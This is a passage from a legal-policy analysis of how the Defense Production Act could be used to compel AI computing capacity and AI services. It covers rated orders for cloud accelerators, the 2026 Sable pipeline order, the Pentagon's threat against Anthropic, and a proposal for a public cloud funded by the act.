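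Existing rated orders also affect which customers lose capacity. If 10,000 of the committed accelerators were already serving a DO order, a new DO order could not displace it, and the customers using the other 85,000 would bear the whole loss. A DX order could displace the earlier DO order as well. If a contract for 20,000 accelerators ended just before the delivery date, the company could fill the new order without interrupting anyone.

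Suppose Commerce had instead ordered the company to set aside 10% of its capacity, or 10,000 accelerators. The company already had 5,000 spare, so it would have to take the other 5,000 from its customers. The table compares these two orders with a smaller set-aside spread over five identical companies.

| Order | Accelerators obtained or reserved | Taken from customers | Customers' loss over 90 days |
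|---|---|---|---|
| Rated order for 20,000 at one company | 20,000 | 15,000 | 32.4 million GPU-hours |
| 10% set-aside at one company | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10.8 million GPU-hours |
| 4% set-aside at each of five companies | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |

The 10% set-aside takes less capacity from customers but reserves only half as much. If the order for 20,000 accelerators arrived, the company could start half of the work at once and would have to take another 10,000 accelerators from customers for the rest. Customers would again lose 15,000 accelerators while the order ran. The set-aside therefore lets the government start sooner, but some customers lose their capacity earlier. If no rated order arrived, up to 21.6 million GPU-hours could go unused over 90 days.

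Spreading the order across five companies would displace nobody, because each has 5,000 accelerators free and would reserve only 4,000. It would also fit the regulation's requirement to share the burden fairly among suppliers. But the government would get five separate groups of 4,000 accelerators instead of one connected cluster.

### Who bears the cost

The government pays for what it orders, so the cloud company gets its usual price. The displaced customers may get nothing.

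Section 707 of the act protects companies from liability for damages when they break a contract to comply with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A customer could still sue if the company used the order as an excuse to cancel more contracts than necessary. Section 707 does not require the government to cover the company's own losses. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), chemical companies that had made Agent Orange under DPA orders wanted the government to reimburse what they had paid to settle veterans' lawsuits. The Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that section 707 gives immunity and not indemnity.

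Displaced customers would also struggle to get compensation from the government. The Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property, and a contract can count as property. But in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a customer had lost the cheap steel it had contracted for when the government requisitioned the steel company's entire output for a year. The Supreme Court held that the government owed the customer nothing because it had frustrated the contract rather than taken it.

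A customer with rights in the physical asset has a better case for compensation. In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court awarded compensation to a paper mill after the government took water the mill had a right to use. Most cloud customers have only a promise of service, so their position is closer to Omnia's. A developer that owns the servers it keeps in a rented building would have a stronger claim.

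### Why the government cannot simply seize a data centre

Title II of the original act included a power to seize property. In April 1952, with a strike about to stop steel production during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills, but he did not use Title II. The government's lawyers later argued that the Title II procedure was too cumbersome and slow for the crisis.

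In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman because he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion, which later courts have relied on heavily, that a president's power is weakest when it conflicts with the will of Congress.

Congress let Title II expire the following year, along with the titles on wages and prices, labour disputes and credit, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. It kept Title I, Title III on financing new capacity, and the general provisions in Title VII. A president who wanted to seize a data centre today would therefore need a power outside the DPA.

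A few other laws do add something:

- The Selective Service Act lets the President order goods for the armed forces and take over a plant whose owner refuses. Its wording concerns "articles or materials", so it fits the purchase of chips better than the rental of machine time.
- The Communications Act lets the President take control of communications facilities in a war or when war threatens, with compensation. Lawyers could argue over whether a data centre is such a facility.
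- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. It could cut a foreign customer off from an American cluster, but it does not put the government's own job on the machines.
- The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order changes in how electricity is generated and supplied in an emergency, which could help keep a data centre running.

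### When the act expires

Title I and most of the rest of the act were due to expire on 30 September 2026. Congress extended them to 11 December in a short-term spending law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027.

The evidence for the new date is strong but indirect. Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft from 2 August, replaces the September date with 11 December. The Senate passed the bill on 8 August and the House passed it on 1 September (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). The Congressional Record (2026) shows that the version before the House still had a division with the draft's title. Trump signed the bill on 2 September. Somebody could have removed section 2004 between the draft and the vote, but this is unlikely, and the Interior Department was still making rules under the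 Defense Production Act in December.

Another extension of the DPA is uncertain. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that, as of 30 November, Congress had passed no spending measure that would run beyond 11 December. Even if Congress passes one in time, the measure will have to extend the DPA explicitly.

The act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies cannot place new rated contracts during a lapse or add ratings to existing unrated ones. They can arguably still place rated orders under an earlier rated contract if that contract lets them order as needs arise. In Haynes Boone's example, a 90-day order that a company accepted on 10 December would continue, but the Defense Department could not rely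 on Title I for a new contract on 12 December.

Section 707's immunity and the President's power under section 101(c) to set priorities for domestic energy supplies survive a lapse of the Defense Production Act. The priority powers in the Selective Service Act also remain available. President George H. W. Bush delegated them to the Commerce Department in January 1991, during the earlier lapse and days before the air campaign against Iraq.

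### H.R. 7688's proposed emergency trigger

H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the act to 30 September 2031 and restrict Title I. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would let the President use the priority power only to address a national emergency that the President has declared, a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act, or a public health emergency. An agency can currently put a rating on a routine order for radar sets when there is no emergency.

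The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would add the same Title I changes to the annual defence bill.

The emergency trigger would probably restrain a president less than it appears to, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and can keep them going for years. The emergency over malicious cyber activity that Biden cited in 2023 dated from 2015, and a president could plausibly connect an order for compute to it. Still, the government would have to name the emergency its order addressed, and a company could then challenge the connection in court.

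The bill would also limit government control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market to one year, which the President could extend by up to 180 days after reporting to Congress (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). This limit uses the same words as the existing condition in section 101(b), so it would apply to the rationing of accelerators. It would not clearly apply to the rationing of machine time, and it would not limit a rated order for a single cluster.

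## The 2026 Sable pipeline order: compelling a company to provide a service

A rated order moves the government up a supplier's queue of customers. It is less settled whether Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) also lets the government make a company start a service it doesn't provide to anyone. In March 2026 the Energy Department ordered Sable Offshore, a Houston oil company, to reopen a pipeline that California's regulators had kept shut. The Justice Department supplied a legal opinion whose reasoning could also apply to other industries, including cloud computing.

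### From the spill to the restart

On 19 May 2015 an underground pipeline ruptured near Refugio State Beach in Santa Barbara County and spilled nearly 3,000 barrels of crude oil. The pipeline then stayed shut for almost eleven years. Its owner, Plains All American, settled with the federal government and California in 2020, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States of America v. Plains All American Pipeline L.P*. Plains agreed to pay about $20 million in penalties and another $20 million for damage to natural resources. It also accepted a consent decree (a settlement that a court can enforce) that required it to get the California State Fire Marshal's permission before restarting the line.

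Sable bought the pipeline and the offshore oilfield that feeds it in 2024, according to the Santa Barbara County Superior Court, but did not get all the state approvals it needed. In December 2025 its lawyers asked the Energy Department for an order under the DPA "requiring Sable to operate" both, on the theory that a federal order would override the state laws blocking it. California alleges in its Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that Sable acted because it was "undercapitalized and desperate to begin generating revenue".

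The Energy Department asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether the theory was right. Its opinion, *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026), dated 3 March, concluded that it was. The office accepted Sable's facts without verifying them. The opinion repeated Sable's description of the field as the largest known offshore oilfield in the United States. The Energy Department's order, ten days later, called it "one of the largest".

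On 13 March President Trump signed an executive order that lets agency heads who already hold delegated DPA powers use them without first sending him a recommendation, according to Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the Sable order the same day. Sable restarted the pipeline on 14 March, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Trump orders restart of California offshore oil transport* (2026).

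The Department of Energy's *Pipeline Capacity Prioritization and Allocation Order* (2026) requires Sable to accept and perform contracts to carry oil from the field as long as the pipeline has room. Sable's customers must use the pipeline in preference to trucks or ships, and they negotiate their own contracts with the company. Sable reports the volumes to the department every month. The order does not commit the government to buy any oil. It has no end date and lasts until "the conditions necessitating" it abate or the department directs otherwise.

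### Does allocating a service include compelling it?

Section 101(a) lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. Allocating usually means dividing up what already exists, so one could read the power as covering distribution but not production.

The Office of Legal Counsel rejects that reading, mainly because the act defines services to include "any effort that is needed for or incidental to" producing an industrial resource. The office reasons that if the President can allocate the effort that goes into production, he can allocate productive capacity, which he can only do by making the owner produce. It also notes that the President may allocate "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary. Congress wrote the act partly to secure productive capacity, and the office thinks this purpose would mean little if the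 President could only "shuffle existing inventory".

The definition is good evidence that the power covers work as well as goods, but weaker evidence that it covers work nobody is doing. An official could allocate an operating trucking firm's hours without being able to make a closed firm reopen. The priority power, in the other half of section 101(a), also counts against the opinion, because there Congress expressly let the President require capable companies to accept and perform contracts. Congress would have had less reason to say so if "allocate" already covered compelled production.

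On the other hand, the act already provides for compelled service through its priority power, and the Commerce Department's regulation already counts directives as allocation orders.

The precedents help the government less than they seem to. In *Johnson v. Tyson Foods* (2022), a federal court in Texas held that the allocation power let the President require meat plants to stay open during the COVID-19 pandemic. Those plants were already operating, and the company was using the order as a defence against a lawsuit rather than resisting it. The Office of Legal Counsel advised in 1982 that the government could make pipelines perform oil transport contracts, but that advice assumes there are contracts to perform.

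Wright had a second source of authority in section 101(c), the separate clause on energy, which lets the President use the same powers "to maximize domestic energy supplies". Dividing up oil already out of the ground does little to maximize supply, so compelled production fits this clause better. According to the opinion, the authority to compel production is "even more pronounced" there. The government's reading is therefore fairly strong for energy. For anything else, the government has to rely on section 101(a) alone, and a court could reasonably go either way.

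### Can an order override state law?

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal order overrides a state law when a company cannot obey both. Lawyers call this preemption. The parties in the Sable cases dispute whether Congress authorised orders of this kind, not the general principle. In its amended complaint, quoted in Mealey's *California* (2026), California argues that the act "contains no provision indicating that it displaces judicial power or state power".

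The Office of Legal Counsel replies that Congress need not mention state law when it gives the President power to regulate companies. This is a respectable argument, but it depends on the act letting the President compel production. If the act does not, an order to produce is invalid and cannot override state law.

The opinion also relies on the immunity in section 707, which it reads as an express override of state law. But the text is narrower, protecting a company from "damages or penalties", which a court imposes after the company has acted. It doesn't obviously stop a state from requiring a permit, or a judge from ordering a company to stop work. The opinion partly addresses this by treating contempt sanctions (the fines and imprisonment courts use to enforce their orders) as penalties.

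The office accepts that a state law gives way only if it conflicts with the order. If a company can comply with both, the state law might well survive. The office suggested that an order could remove any doubt by naming the state laws it is meant to override. Wright's order includes Sable's complaints about particular state measures, but its directions to the company do not name any law that Sable may disregard.

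Courts may have little power to review whether an order was needed. The act lets the President allocate to the extent "he shall deem necessary or appropriate", and the opinion concludes that judges probably cannot review that judgment under the statute that normally governs review of agency decisions. They can still decide what the act permits. Goldberg (2026) interviewed Patrick Jacobi, a former Justice Department lawyer, for *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States*. Jacobi argues that, since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts owe no deference to the government's "novel interpretation". James Coleman, a professor of energy law at the University of Minnesota, calls the issue unsettled and does not predict how an appeal will go.

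### What the courts have decided

Two of the rulings had little to do with the DPA. In May 2026 a federal court refused to stop Sable from using the part of the pipeline under a state park. Khan of Reuters reports that California's parks department lost because it had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm while the case continued.

On 17 June a state appeal court upheld an injunction that the California Coastal Commission had won in 2025 over pipeline work without coastal permits. The State of California's *Summary of State Regulation of Crude Oil Pipelines in Santa Barbara County* (2026) records that Sable had filed its last brief in January, two months before Wright's order. Sable has asked the California Supreme Court to review the decision.

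In the summer of 2025, in a case brought by environmental groups, a state trial court in Santa Barbara prohibited Sable from restarting the pipeline without all the necessary approvals. The Trump administration argued that the DPA order overrode this injunction, but Judge Donna Geck kept the injunction in force in April 2026, the Miami Herald reports. Geck found nothing that permits a company under a DPA order to violate other laws, but oil continued to flow through the pipeline after her ruling.

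On 14 July Judge Dolly Gee, of the federal court in Los Angeles, dismissed Sable's lawsuit against Santa Barbara County over permits for the pipeline system, without deciding whether the DPA overrides state law or county permits. Sable may file again. It had not identified any existing contracts that would have to give way to those with priority under the order, and Gee wrote that the argument that no such contracts were needed "appears to be an erroneous conclusion of law".

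Judge Stephen Wilson, of the same court, did decide that question on 19 August, in a single order covering four cases:

- **California's lawsuit against Wright.** Wilson refused to suspend the order while the case continues. According to Sable Offshore Corp.'s *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Wilson found that California had not raised "even serious questions on the merits" of its validity.
- **Sable's lawsuit against the head of the parks department.** Wilson declared that the order bars the department from suing to stop Sable from complying with it by running the pipeline. This was a final judgment.
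- **The consent decree.** Wilson gave the State Fire Marshal's role to the federal pipeline safety agency, but kept the substance of some of the state's safety rules. Wilson also fined Sable $1.449 million for restarting without the Fire Marshal's permission.
- **The environmental groups' case.** Wilson returned it to the state court, with a warning that state courts may not enforce state laws that might burden Sable's compliance with the order.

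According to Goldberg, the reasoning is that the act explicitly lets the President compel private parties to allocate resources and "also implicitly provides authority to preempt state law". The government clearly won on both steps of the opinion. But Wilson fined Sable under the consent decree, even though the Office of Legal Counsel had predicted that section 707 would protect the company from such penalties.

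Wilson and Gee also seem to disagree about how much the act depends on contracts. Gee cited *Hercules*, a 1994 appeal decision in the Agent Orange litigation, to support the view that the act is about putting some contracts ahead of others. Wilson read *Hercules* as limited to liability from reordering contracts or from allocation, and disagreed with it insofar as it rules out immunity from other kinds of claim. Jacobi sees tension between the two rulings. Coleman is not sure they conflict, but thinks Wilson saw a stronger clash between the state's action and the order.

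One trial judge's interpretation does not bind other judges, so the appeals matter. California appealed on 20 August, and the head of the parks department appealed a day later. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. Wright* showed no appeal decision by mid-November. The government's motion to dismiss California's case and the Fire Marshal's request that Wilson reconsider the new decree were also undecided. California and environmental groups have separately challenged federal permits for the pipeline, but those petitions concern pipeline regulation, not the DPA order.

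### Applying the reasoning to a data centre

Beveridge & Diamond's *New DOJ OLC Opinion Authorizes Broad Use of the Defense Production Act* describes the opinion's potential scope as much broader than this pipeline. But no court has applied the opinion to computing, so what follows is analysis rather than a statement of the law.

The act's definition of "facilities" includes all types of buildings and the services relating to their use, which would cover both a data centre and the work of running it. An order modelled on Wright's could require a company to accept government jobs up to the capacity of its cluster. The March executive order would let the Commerce Secretary issue such an order without going to the President first.

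The government would hardly need the Sable reasoning for a company that already rents out its machines. It could place a rated order and let the company displace other customers. The reasoning matters more for a company that could reject a rated order under the own-use exemption. Commerce would have to use an allocation order to make that company serve an outside customer, which is much closer to telling Sable to open its pipeline. The company would still be running its machines as they are. Demanding a changed product, such as a model without its usual restrictions, raises a further problem that the Sable case did not involve.

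Spare capacity is the closest parallel. The pipeline was empty, so restarting it displaced no existing customers. An order to use idle accelerators would not displace anyone either, though it would not help with accelerators kept in storage because there isn't enough electricity to run them.

Under Wilson's reasoning, a federal order could override state limits on electricity. Suppose a state rule lets a data centre run its backup generators for at most 100 hours a year, and a federal order requires it to keep a cluster running through a month-long grid failure. If the company has no other source of power, it cannot obey both. The result may be different if the limit comes from a permit that the state issues under a federal law such as the Clean Air Act. Coleman makes this point about the Clean Water Act, under which states keep their permitting authority. California's SB 53 would probably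 still apply, since a developer can publish a safety plan and run the government's jobs at the same time.

The energy clause, section 101(c), does not cover computing, so the government would lose its best textual argument for compelled production in a computing case. At most, the Energy Department might apply the clause to an idle power station near the data centre.

Wright could also rely on the national energy emergency that Trump had declared in January 2025. A computing order would need its own explanation of why national defence required the cluster. Under current law, it would not need a declared emergency, as the Office of Legal Counsel stresses, but H.R. 7688 would require one for priority orders.

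The biggest difference is that Sable asked for the order and then joined California's lawsuit to defend it. The Fire Marshal rejected Sable's claim that the order was an event beyond its control, and in a letter, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) similarly objected to Sable's argument that it is merely complying with a government order. California has argued that Wright exceeded his powers, but no judge in these cases has heard that argument from a company being forced to produce. A cloud company about to lose its customers' business would have good reason to make it, and could add objections Sable had no interest in raising, such as a claim for compensation.

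## The 2026 threats to use the act against Anthropic and Nvidia

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its AI model Claude for every lawful purpose. Unlike Sable, which asked for its order, Anthropic did not want one. Hegseth never issued the order, so no court has decided whether it would have been lawful.

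### The ultimatum to Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. Hegseth believed that no supplier should have a veto over the military.

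At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on Friday 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from defence work, or might use the DPA instead.

Accounts differ on what a DPA order would have required. Anthropic's head of policy told the court that an order would have compelled the company to provide its services without the restrictions, and the government did not dispute this. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* cites a senior defence official who described a broader order that would make Anthropic adapt the model itself. Another official said the Pentagon was still negotiating because "we need them and we need them now."

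Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain-risk designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company.

That ban threatened Anthropic's computing capacity because Amazon and Google, which supply it, are both military contractors. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that Anthropic would have lost the capacity it needs to operate. The DPA order would have left that capacity in place.

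A day later OpenAI announced its own contract for classified work. It said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, although the published wording may allow nearly all lawful uses.

### Where the litigation stands

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon was relying on two procurement laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the bans on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and Lin held that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for public criticism. The DPA threat counted against the government because Hegseth had proposed to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a danger.

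The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the government by two votes to one on 25 September, in a case about a broader law from 2018. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that this law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever the motive. The court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

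Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, since the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

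Neither court ruled on the DPA. Lin's March injunction expressly left the government free to take any lawful step available to it on 27 February, so a DPA order remained possible if the act allows one.

### Priority access to the existing service

Whether the act allows such an order depends on what the government demands. The Commerce Department's regulation lets a company reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", so the argument is largely about whether the government wants an existing product or a new one.

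The Pentagon could most easily justify a demand for priority access, which would put its requests to Claude ahead of other customers'. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls this power well established and notes that agencies regularly use it to buy software and IT services.

A defence consultant suggested to Axios that Anthropic could argue the government's version of Claude is custom-built software, not a commercial product. This argument looks weak for a version that already exists. Agencies routinely put ratings on orders for purpose-built military equipment, and a company is still a supplier if it makes a product for only one customer.

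But priority access would not have given Hegseth what he wanted. Anthropic could have insisted on its regular terms of sale, so the Pentagon would have had faster access to Claude with both restrictions still in place.

### The same model without usage restrictions

The government would argue that removing two clauses from a contract does not change the product. Anthropic's military usage policy was a "purely contractual limit" that the company could not enforce by technical means, and it could not see the Pentagon's prompts. These facts helped Anthropic before Lin, because a company with no access to a running model can hardly sabotage it, but in a DPA case they would help the government, because the Pentagon would be getting the same software. Anthropic had also given military customers looser terms than commercial ones, so it would struggle to argue that one set of terms defines Claude.

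Anthropic would reply that it sells a service with conditions attached and offers no one a version of Claude without the two restrictions. It could also rely on the exemption for regular terms, since its military policy had always included both.

The Commerce Department could override that exemption or use the allocation power, which includes the phrase "upon such conditions". Rozenshtein thinks this broad wording arguably favours the government, but he also quotes the legal researcher Charlie Bullock, who considers neither side's argument "a slam dunk". The wording most naturally covers conditions that the government attaches when it distributes a resource. Using it to remove the seller's conditions would extend that reading, though not by much. The government probably has a slightly better case.

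Winning the dispute with Anthropic might have gained the Pentagon less than it expected. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Changing a contract does not remove refusals that come from a model's training, so if the military version refused a task for that reason, the Pentagon would need a different model.

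### A retrained model

Retraining looks much more like making a new product. According to undisputed evidence before Lin, Anthropic cannot update Claude as it would ordinary software and must train a new model to replace the old one. The government could answer that developers often start from an existing model's parameters and adjust them, which is closer to modifying a product than to inventing one. It could also point out that the act's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item.

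Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, have argued that the government can require companies to accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make. James Baker, the former military appeals judge, argues that if Congress had intended this, it should have said so clearly. The August ruling in the Sable case helps the government a little, because Judge Wilson accepted that the act can compel production. But Sable only had to run its pipeline as it was.

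There is a practical difficulty too. An order would bind the company, but the researchers who know how to retrain Claude could resign.

Anthropic would also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before the executive acts on a matter of great economic or political importance. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that an emergency power to "regulate" imports did not let the President impose tariffs. Endrias and Rozenshtein explain that three justices found no exception to the doctrine for emergency or national security laws, and treated the lack of historical precedent as a sign that the President had gone too far. Anthropic could likewise argue that the lack of precedent for forced retraining is a sign of overreach.

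The comparison is limited because three justices are not a majority and because the DPA, unlike a law about regulating imports, explicitly lets the President require companies to accept contracts. A court might also decide that an order to one company is not a major question. The major questions doctrine therefore gives a company some help in challenging an order to retrain a model, but almost none in challenging a demand for priority access.

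The closest earlier cases are from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to use the All Writs Act, a general law that fills gaps in courts' powers, to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request, finding that it wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer". The government would have a stronger case under the DPA, because Congress did give it power to compel companies in that act. Still, the Apple cases suggest that judges may be reluctant to make a company's engineers build something that defeats the company's safeguards.

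Finally, Anthropic could argue that forced retraining violates its freedom of speech. If deciding how a model responds is an editorial choice, the government would be compelling the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some algorithmic selection of content as protected expression, but several justices were sceptical about how far this goes. Lin's free-speech ruling does not settle the point because it concerned punishment for Anthropic's public statements. The D.C. Circuit disagreed with her on that question in its own case, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The compelled-speech argument is also much weaker against removing contractual restrictions, because that would not change Claude's responses.

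### A share of computing capacity

Hegseth did not demand any of Anthropic's computing capacity, but such a demand would fit the act better than a demand for retraining. If the Commerce Department ordered an AI company to give defence jobs 10% of its accelerator time for 90 days, the company would not have to design or change anything, because an accelerator runs whatever software its user loads. The government would be dividing up existing capacity, which is what allocation ordinarily means.

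The other objections would also be weaker against such an order. During the Korean War the government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production, so a court would be less likely to see the order as unprecedented. Giving up machine time also doesn't require a company to express anything. An order that singled out a critic of the government could still be unlawful retaliation, as Anthropic successfully argued before Lin.

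A company that used its machines only for its own work could still invoke the own-use exemption against a rated order. But Anthropic rents most of its capacity, so the government would more likely send the order to Amazon or Google. Anthropic would then lose capacity as their customer, with little prospect of compensation.

However, an order for compute would not have solved the Pentagon's problem in February, because accelerators alone would not have given it Claude. Such an order makes sense for a government that already has a model to run or wants to train its own.

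### The discussions about Nvidia

In November 2026 the act came up in a dispute over Nvidia's leadership that did not involve a contract. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November, 11 days after he resigned. The *Washington Post*, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and others had discussed whether threatening to use the DPA could pressure the board to bring Huang back.

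The Pentagon denies this. According to *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026), an official said the conversations "never happened" and that none of Hegseth, Feinberg and Under Secretary Emil Michael had proposed it. Michael had also led the negotiations with Anthropic. Trump publicly claimed to have "convinced" the board, but this does not show that anyone mentioned the act.

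The President could not have used the act to reinstate Huang directly. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* notes that the act does not let the President make personnel changes at a private company. Title I covers contracts, materials, services and facilities, not a board's choice of chief executive.

An unnamed administration official told the *Post* that the government could instead "force Nvidia to shift more of its production to military projects". Rated orders could do this in part, by putting military buyers ahead of Nvidia's commercial customers, but only for chips the military needs. Nvidia also relies on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, where an American order has no direct force. Cook writes that the shift would cut into Nvidia's potential profits. Since the government would pay the usual price, most of the lost profit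 would come from customers who gave up waiting and bought elsewhere.

A court might also ask why the government placed the orders. If officials wanted a different chief executive rather than more chips, national defence would be a pretext. Lin rejected the government's explanation for the Anthropic designation partly on that ground.

### How an unused power works as leverage

The government can threaten to use the act without making official findings, drawing up a plan or spending money, and a threat usually gives a court nothing to review. The threatened company has to decide what to do before it knows whether the order would be lawful. If it ignores an actual order that turns out to be lawful, its executives may face prosecution. Bullock expects a company in this position to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which can take only days. Baker has observed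 that the mere availability of a power can be enough to get results through consultation. Legal uncertainty therefore helps the government, as long as the company cannot be confident of winning.

The two 2026 episodes are poor evidence that such threats work. Anthropic refused despite the threat, and it is not clear that anyone threatened Nvidia. But successful threats are harder to observe, because a company that gives in quietly has no reason to publicise it. The supply-chain-risk ruling may have made future threats more effective. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Anthropic made a similar argument in its rehearing request, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

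People in both parties have objected to the broad use of national security powers against AI companies. Republicans called it "overreach" when President Biden used the DPA only to require reports. Compelling a company to change its product would go much further. In the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic's supporters included Leon Panetta, a Democratic former defence secretary, as well as the libertarian Cato Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union. Their briefs concerned the designation, not the DPA threat, but both actions raise the worry that officials can use a security law to win a contract dispute.

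Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, raising the reasonable concern that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses. But a military that dislikes a supplier's terms can usually buy from someone else, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors. The argument for compulsion is strongest when there is no adequate substitute. That was closer to the truth in February, when Claude was the only model in use on the military's classified systems. Rozenshtein would rather have Congress decide what the military may do with AI than leave the Pentagon and a company to settle it in a contract.

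## A proposal to buy a public cloud with Defense Production Act money

Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA) also lets the government buy goods, lend to companies or subsidise them to build up American industry. In *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, Joel Dodge (2024) proposed using this power to buy accelerators for a government-owned cloud. Narechania and Sitaraman had already argued for such a "public option". Dodge, writing for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, wanted to show that a president could start one even if Congress never voted money specifically for it.

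### Dodge's plan

The plan has five steps:

1. The President declares accelerators essential to national defence.
2. The President makes the written findings that Title III requires before a purchase, or waives them.
3. A federal agency buys the chips for government use.
4. The agency puts a Title I priority rating on the order to get ahead of commercial buyers.
5. The agency pays from the DPA Fund, a Treasury account to which Congress regularly adds money.

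An executive order would set up the cloud as a pilot, perhaps within the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers computing time. Dodge expects the cloud to serve mainly government users at first and open to "citizen researchers" later.

The first step is the easiest to defend. According to Dodge, the Defense Department initiated nearly all of the $4.6 billion the federal government spent on AI in 2023. In 2003 Congress widened the act's definition of national defence to cover critical infrastructure, including "cyber-based" systems. Congress drew partly on the work of a commission that had included computing equipment in that category. President Reagan used the act in the 1980s to support machine intelligence research.

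The fourth step may be easier than Dodge assumes, because section 101(b) probably does not require the President to find that the chips are scarce and critical before a single order is rated. But the rating would not bind TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

### What section 303 requires

The purchasing power is in section 303 of the act. Before signing a contract, the President must personally find, in writing and with an explanation, that:

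- the item is essential to national defence
- American industry cannot reasonably be expected to provide the capability in time without government action
- a purchase or other Title III action is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need.

The third finding is the hard one to make for a public cloud, because an agency can also rent accelerators. Dodge argues that persistent shortages would make Title III the most practical way to get accelerators. That claim was reasonable in 2024, but it depends on the market at the time the President signs.

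If total spending on one shortfall would exceed $50 million, the President must notify two congressional committees and wait 30 days, and Congress must pass an act authorising the higher amount. Dodge cites a price of up to $30,000 for an H100, and at $30,000 each, $50 million would buy about 1,667. Congress has raised the limit for particular goods before, to $85 million for high-purity beryllium and $200 million for radiation-resistant electronics. Dodge suggests raising it to several hundred million dollars for accelerators.

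But a president can waive the findings and the limits during any national emergency that Congress or the President has declared. The text does not require the emergency to be related to the purchase. Without an emergency, the President can still waive them by determining that action is necessary to avert a shortage that would "severely impair national defense capability". The Congressional Research Service notes that presidents of both parties have used the waiver fairly regularly, so the $50 million limit applies only if a president chooses not to waive it.

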